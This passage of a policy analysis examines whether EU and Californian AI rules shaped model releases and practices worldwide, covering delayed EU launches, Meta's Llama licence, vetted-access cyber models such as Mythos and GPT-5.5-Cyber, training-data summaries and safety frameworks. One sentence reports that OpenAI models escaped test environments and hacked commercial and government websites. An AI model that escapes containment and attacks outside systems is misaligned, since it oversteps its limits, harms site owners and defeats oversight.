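According to GovAI, data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. Under the theory, rules about training data should be the hardest to confine to one region. In these cases, however, companies often seem to have trained the model as they wished and kept it out of Europe, at least for a time.

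#### What the study can show about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, which ended before the Commission could enforce them. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, the researchers cautioned that enforcement might create new barriers.

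A law can also affect a launch before the law applies. In October 2024 OpenAI offered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with the chatbot aloud, in the UK but not yet in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the AI Act was given as the explanation, although none of the Act's main duties yet applied. A company that delays a product for this reason may be waiting to see how strict the law will be.

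GovAI's count also leaves out many AI products that are not language models, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora and Apple's Siri AI assistant. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans still could not use Sora, which had launched elsewhere the month before. In June 2026 Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU without giving a release date. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms. According to Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Apple said that regulators had rejected all its proposals. A count of all AI products might therefore show less improvement than GovAI's count of language models.

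### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it could not check each user's location on its own servers and used the licence to restrict use by region instead. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included two multimodal models that could take images as well as text. The licence gave individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there no rights to these two models, but they could still use the text-only ones.

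The terms exempted people using products that others had built with the models. A company in Texas could therefore put a multimodal Llama model into an app and offer it to people in Berlin, but a company in Berlin could not use the same model, even for customers in Brazil. Meta had divided the market by where the licensee was based, so European software companies lost more than European consumers did.

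Meta used the same clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. Every Llama 4 model could process images, so the clause excluded European licensees from the whole family.

A licence does little to keep a model out of a market because it does not stop anyone from copying the file. Once one person has downloaded the weights, others can get them from another website without dealing with Meta. The Brussels think tank CEPS makes this point in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but Italians could still download the weights. CEPS wants the EU to put duties on the platforms that distribute such files, including GitHub and Hugging Face.

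The licence probably deterred large companies more than it deterred hobbyists, because large companies have lawyers who would notice the clause and products that Meta could easily find. Meta may not have needed a stricter barrier, because a clear exclusion can help a developer argue that it has not placed a model on the EU market.

Meta also lost little in direct sales by excluding the EU, because it gave Llama away. A company that sells subscriptions loses European revenue every day it delays a model there. This may be one reason Meta held back a larger share of its releases than the other three companies did.

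Meta has since moved to closed flagship models, now called Muse, although it has published a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, distilled from a larger one. On October 12, 2026, it released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, to developers through its own API and coding tool. Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

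Keeping the weights on its own servers would let Meta restrict access by market much more effectively than a licence clause would. Meta would probably not lose the AI Act's exemption for open models by doing so, because models with systemic risk do not get the exemption anyway, as CEPS notes.

### Trusted-access programmes

Some models are available only to customers the developer has vetted. GovAI names three from early 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind. These are staged releases, in which developers give different groups access at different times or with different safeguards.

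Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2 it announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week later, again limiting access to vetted partners.

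*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes OpenAI's three levels of access. Its examples concern an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

| Version | Who can use it | What it did in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Refused to write an exploit for a published flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Security workers whom OpenAI has vetted | Wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target |
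| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure | Ran the exploit against a live test target |

The second level gives approved users the public model with less restrictive screening, so they get fewer refusals during legitimate work. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.5-Cyber by training the model itself to be more permissive, which makes it a late fork. The company did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. To get wider access, users must accept stronger identity checks and protect their accounts against phishing.

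Vetting costs more per customer than checking a network address, but the developer learns much more from it. A developer can afford to vet a few hundred organisations, but vetting a hundred million members of the public would be much harder. A developer that knows each customer can also add or remove a country's organisations without affecting anyone else.

#### How European bodies fared

European institutions got access to Mythos later than American and British ones. Before June, Anthropic had given access to about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and more recently to British financial institutions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks relied on, but no EU institution could see the results. The European Central Bank and euro area finance ministers demanded access,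 and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for it.

Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, which would make it the first EU body to have it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then negotiated terms for months, and the American order of June 12 interrupted access for everyone. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after the first partners received it.

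ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, among the first outside the US to test the original Mythos, reportedly did not have version 5.1 either. The UK is outside the AI Act, so European regulation probably does not explain why ENISA lacked version 5.1.

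OpenAI was quicker to offer access. IAPP reported that in May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer its new model. European businesses also received GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica, according to Raconteur. ENISA later received a newer security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

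OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had waited five months for Mythos after Anthropic announced it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which had never made Mythos generally available. OpenAI had also divided access by country. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it confined the limited release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

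ENISA got access to Mythos less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models like it. The Commission has not said whether that power helped ENISA get access. The two are working on a plan for European access to advanced models that includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Anthropic has said it is developing a more standard programme for vetted users but has given no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

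### Two readings of the record

Withheld products may show that strict rules are losing their reach, since a company that keeps a model out of Europe does not have to change it for other markets. CER warned in January 2025 that the number of delayed and withheld services seemed to be growing, which might mean the EU had pushed the Brussels Effect too far. GovAI's 56 cases support this reading for the period they cover, because the companies seem to have responded to regulation by holding back a model, whereas the Brussels Effect predicts that they would change it for everyone.

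The fall in delays suggests instead that companies prefer to comply once they understand the law and have enough European revenue at stake. CER itself observed that technology companies had often threatened to leave Europe or withhold services, then changed their minds. For publicly released language models, the record up to May 2026 fits this explanation better, because the delays had stopped even though the GDPR was still in force.

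A simultaneous launch does not show that the developer applied European rules everywhere. It may instead have given Europeans different settings, or learned that regulators would accept what it was already doing. GovAI's explanation partly supports the last possibility, since clearer guidance can end a delay without any change to the model.

The rules may also change. Markeviciute writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering a proposal to make data rules more workable for AI development. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and applying them too rigidly could cause new delays. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, wants policymakers to account for the risk of delay when they write and enforce such rules.

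Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it considered the model dangerous, and the American government then restricted access further, so neither reading explains these restrictions well. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Europe could relax its laws without getting such a model any sooner.

The releases since enforcement began in August 2026 have not clearly tested the AI Act. ENISA's quick access to Astra shows that OpenAI was willing to cooperate with a European agency, but not that it changed the model to satisfy European law. In late September OpenAI postponed another model over security concerns (Euronews, *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns*, 2026). The postponement is not good evidence of the Act's effect either, because OpenAI had faced weeks of criticism over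 models that had escaped from test environments and hacked commercial and government websites.

A better test would be a model that a developer launched publicly in the United States but withheld from the EU because of the Act's duties on copyright or systemic risk. Several such cases would support the view that strict rules are losing their reach. If developers kept launching in both places at once, researchers would still need to compare the two versions to find out whether European law had changed the model Americans were getting.

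## What has spread in practice

By December 2026 the AI Act's duties on model developers had applied for 16 months and California's SB 53 for 11, long enough to look for effects on people outside the EU and California. An effect counts here only if a strict rule caused the change, the developer applied it where the rule has no force, and the developer could have confined it to the rule's territory at some cost. Without the last condition, a web page that anyone can read would count as much as a worldwide change to a model, even though nobody decided to extend the page's reach.

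According to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, few countries have copied the EU's AI Act, partly because foreign regulators find it hard to follow. A local copy of the Act therefore rarely explains a change outside the EU.

### The forecasts of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung thought European rules might spread through some general-purpose models, especially if compliance required developers to split off a separate version early in development. They also described how contracts could spread the rules. A company building a hiring tool on someone else's model might need that model to meet European requirements, and would pay its developer to meet them. But if fine-tuning or filtering was enough, the developer could leave the underlying model unchanged.

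They expected the draft Act's documentation and risk management rules for high-risk AI systems to spread more easily than many others, because a company can reuse that work abroad. Checks done for Europe might also reveal a fault that the company would feel obliged to fix everywhere, since an American court could ask why it had left a known fault in place. They speculated that some companies might separate their products to avoid this.

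Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expected the Act to have less effect abroad. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he argued that a company can vary software much more easily than a factory can vary its products. He expected a strong effect on platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, and a weak one on hiring software that a developer builds separately for each employer. A frontier model resembles both, because all its users share the same weights, as LinkedIn's users share a network, but each conversation is separate and the developer can alter it for one user.

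Engler expected most websites with chatbots to tell visitors everywhere that they were talking to a machine, as the Act requires in Europe, because nobody would build a second chatbot to avoid the notice. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the notice to spread only if customers elsewhere came to see it as a sign of honesty, since a company could just as easily show it only to European addresses. When complying everywhere and splitting the product both cost almost nothing, comparing their costs isn't enough to predict what a company will do.

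It would be hard to test who was right by looking at American websites. California passed its own bot disclosure law in 2018, so a notice on an American site may have nothing to do with Europe.

Anderljung and Engler were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In a November 2022 discussion published as interface's *Policy Debate* (2022), Anderljung told Engler that they might agree on the substance and differ only in how they summarised it. Anderljung stressed the difference between early and late forks, and Engler agreed that companies with many local models could easily adapt some of them. But they disagreed about whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. Anderljung thought the EU governments' proposal was heading in the right direction, while Engler called it "deeply confused".

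In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) worried about what would happen if the Act did spread. Because its powers over fundamental rights are limited, the EU based the Act on its power over the single market and modelled it on product safety law. Under that approach, a company estimates a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. This works poorly for rights violations that are hard to measure or that build up from many small intrusions. If companies everywhere adopted the European standard, customers might assume that a compliant product respected their rights, and developers might pay less attention to whatever the standard left out.

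This is a good reason not to assume that protection spreads whenever a rule does. Still, a limited standard is usually better than none, so Almada and Radu's concern is strongest where the European standard replaces something better, such as a stricter local law or a company's own practice. It also applies more to the Act's rules for high-risk systems than to the EU's rules for frontier models, which they considered strict by international comparison.

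### Training-data summaries

The summary of training content is the easiest European requirement to check, because the developer has to publish it. Four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models in the EU without any meaningful summary. OpenAI had described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentioned public internet data and data from partners, users and human trainers. All three companies had explicitly acknowledged the duty by signing the EU's code of practice.

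Open Future suggested that they were waiting until the Commission could enforce it, in August 2026. Later evidence fits that explanation. On August 7, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. It thought another 20 models should have had summaries, not counting older models whose developers have until 2027. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

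In its template, the Commission asks providers which websites their crawlers collected text from, but none named any. Most providers mentioned well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers could not tell which pages the model had learned from. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, which website owners need to know to block them. No summary mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but it could not have learned of any scraping from Anthropic's summary.

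The figure of 20 is less certain than the list of omissions. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, one summary may be enough, but the lab intends to treat such models as separate. Google used a single document for a family of models. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate documents, which often showed important differences between related models.

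European law very probably caused these summaries. The companies had published much less before, and they filled in the EU's form shortly before its deadline. People in other countries benefit too because the summaries are on the open web, but the developers did not choose to extend a European protection to Americans. An author in New York usually could not learn from the summaries whether a company had used her website.

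Compliance is also incomplete in Europe, and a rule that a company ignores there can't change what it does in other countries, such as Brazil. The lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models.

### One framework for California and Brussels

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also write one, but it goes to the Commission, and the public may see only a summary. Several companies had already written voluntary frameworks before either law applied.

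OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28, is both the company's full framework under California law and the public summary of its European framework. OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a separate document. Anthropic similarly uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, according to *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

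| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public document for California | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Document for the EU | A separate framework, with the Californian document as its public summary | The Frontier Compliance Framework covers "other regulatory requirements" |
| Voluntary policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Harmful manipulation in the legal document | Yes, but without finished risk levels | Yes, by July 2026 |

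One public document can therefore serve both governments, but neither company uses one document for everything. OpenAI explains that its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal document and, unlike that document, does not depend on the amount of computing used in training.

The combined documents include requirements from both places. OpenAI defines severe harm as harm that could involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the definitions in American state bills. OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the main laws and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU had added large-scale manipulation, which the American bills don't cover.

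The companies' treatment of manipulation is the best evidence in these documents that a European rule has spread. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. By July 2026 it was describing the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, although the thresholds in its voluntary policy did not. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its voluntary policy but included it in its legal compliance framework. Both companies could have put manipulation in a document for Europe alone, but keeping two public lists of risks would have taken more work and invited questions about the difference.

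#### What the documents leave open

A company with a worldwide framework may still behave differently in different places. In its framework, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if its earlier safety assessment no longer holds, and to consider an update every six months for its most capable models, but only for models subject to the AI Act. Separate US and Irish companies are responsible for compliance, and the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

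The commitment on manipulation is also modest. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set risk levels for manipulation, though it has for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A developer can limit monitoring to one region, and the framework does not specify where OpenAI monitors accounts, so readers cannot tell whether American users' conversations are checked for manipulation.

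Outsiders also have few ways to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify them. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates developers on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

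A report that a developer sends only to a regulator is even less useful to people elsewhere. Once a company publishes a framework, a customer in Brazil can quote it in a complaint and a journalist in Ohio can compare it with what the company does. Neither can do that with a confidential report in Brussels. The report could still help them indirectly if officials demanded a change to the model, or if the developer found a fault while writing the report and corrected the weights that everyone uses. Siegmann and Anderljung described this route in 2022, but outsiders would see at most the correction and might not learn what prompted it.

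### Changes to the models themselves

A person in a country without strict rules benefits more from a safer model than from a document about one. Several changes have reached users worldwide after one government acted, but most had more than one plausible cause.

| Change that reached other countries | Government action behind it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| R1, from DeepSeek, refuses or slants answers about Chinese politics even when people run it themselves | China's rules on generative AI | Researchers have not proved that the rules caused it |
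| X agreed not to train Grok on certain posts by Europeans | A court case by Ireland's privacy regulator | The effect on Grok's answers is unknown |
| The Grok account on X stopped editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia, and an investigation in California | Public outrage gave X the same reason to act |
| Claude Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter on cyberattacks | The American export order of June 2026 | Anthropic also wanted to fix a known weakness |

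R1 comes closest to meeting the test. DeepSeek could probably have confined the restrictions to its own website, as Alibaba largely did with its QwQ model. The clearest example of a government changing what foreigners get from a model therefore involves Chinese censorship.

Grok's training data is the better European example. The cause is well documented because X gave the commitment in a court case. To give Americans a model trained on the excluded posts, X would have needed a second training run, or at least an early fork. Siegmann and Anderljung predict this in their argument about early forks. But the posts covered only a few months, and users probably didn't notice their absence.

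The evidence on the AI Act and SB 53 is weaker. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's accounts of its own framework do not mention any behaviour that either company changed for all users because of these laws. Such changes may still have taken place, since the documents mostly describe procedures and a developer could train a model to be more cautious because of European rules without saying so. An outside researcher could not detect this without knowing how the model would have behaved in the absence of the law.

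Hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated would be easier to study. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it was preparing to comply with laws on such marks by their deadlines. A developer can add the marks when the model responds to a user, so it could easily limit them to the countries that require them. Researchers could request the same text from Paris and from Chicago and check both for a mark. If both had one, and the developer had not used it before the deadline, they would have good evidence that the law had affected users outside its jurisdiction.

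### Practices older than the laws

Much of what the laws now require was already common among large developers. Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 had done so. Anthropic described much of its compliance framework as a development of practices it had followed since 2023, so California's law can hardly be the reason if the company applies those practices worldwide.

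Companies also influenced governments. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice, it presented the frameworks the code requires as building on its own policy. CSIS describes a "coevolution" between governments and companies, in which the strictest American state bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out several of the earlier bill's stricter requirements, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

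Laws can appear more influential than they are. If a law requires only what large developers already do, they will comply quickly, and they will do so everywhere because they never had a reason to vary their practices by market. A simple count of companies with safety frameworks would overstate the law's effect, since it would include frameworks that predate the law.

Developers also copy one another. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's page on California's law, OpenAI's voluntary policy, and guidance from the British government. A European or Californian requirement could therefore influence a competitor's document without that competitor deciding to follow the law. METR has made this easier by publishing its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code and secondarily on companies' existing policies.

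The political scientist Ben Crum thinks such mutual borrowing describes AI regulation better than the Brussels Effect does. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), he argues that governments facing an uncertain technology will watch each other's experiments and copy what seems to work, without any one of them setting the rules. In August 2025, he considered it too early to measure the AI Act's influence. His account fits the safety frameworks well, since ideas have moved in several directions between companies, California and Brussels, but it fits the training-data summaries less well, because the companies published almost nothing of the kind until European law required it.

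A change in a company's practice is more likely to come from a law if it appears close to a deadline, matches something only that law requires, and is missing from the company's voluntary policy. The inclusion of harmful manipulation in Anthropic's framework fits this description, but tests for biological weapons do not. A requirement can also change what one company does and not another. The EU's code expects developers to review their reports on the most capable models every six months, but Anthropic already publishes voluntary risk reports every three to six months.

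Illinois may provide a clearer case. By June 2026 it had approved S.B. 315, a bill that requires outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York had both considered this requirement and dropped it. Anthropic has already committed to outside audits, so better evidence would come from companies that have not. If, shortly before the Illinois requirement took effect, those companies began to commission audits of the models they sell everywhere, existing practice would not explain the change.

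A law can also stop companies from giving up what they already do, an effect that produces no visible change. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic revised its own in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse part of the revision. By July the policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, while the compliance framework also covered cyberattacks and nuclear threats. Anthropic still studies cybersecurity outside those thresholds, but it can no longer drop cyberattacks from its compliance framework as freely as it can change its voluntary policy.
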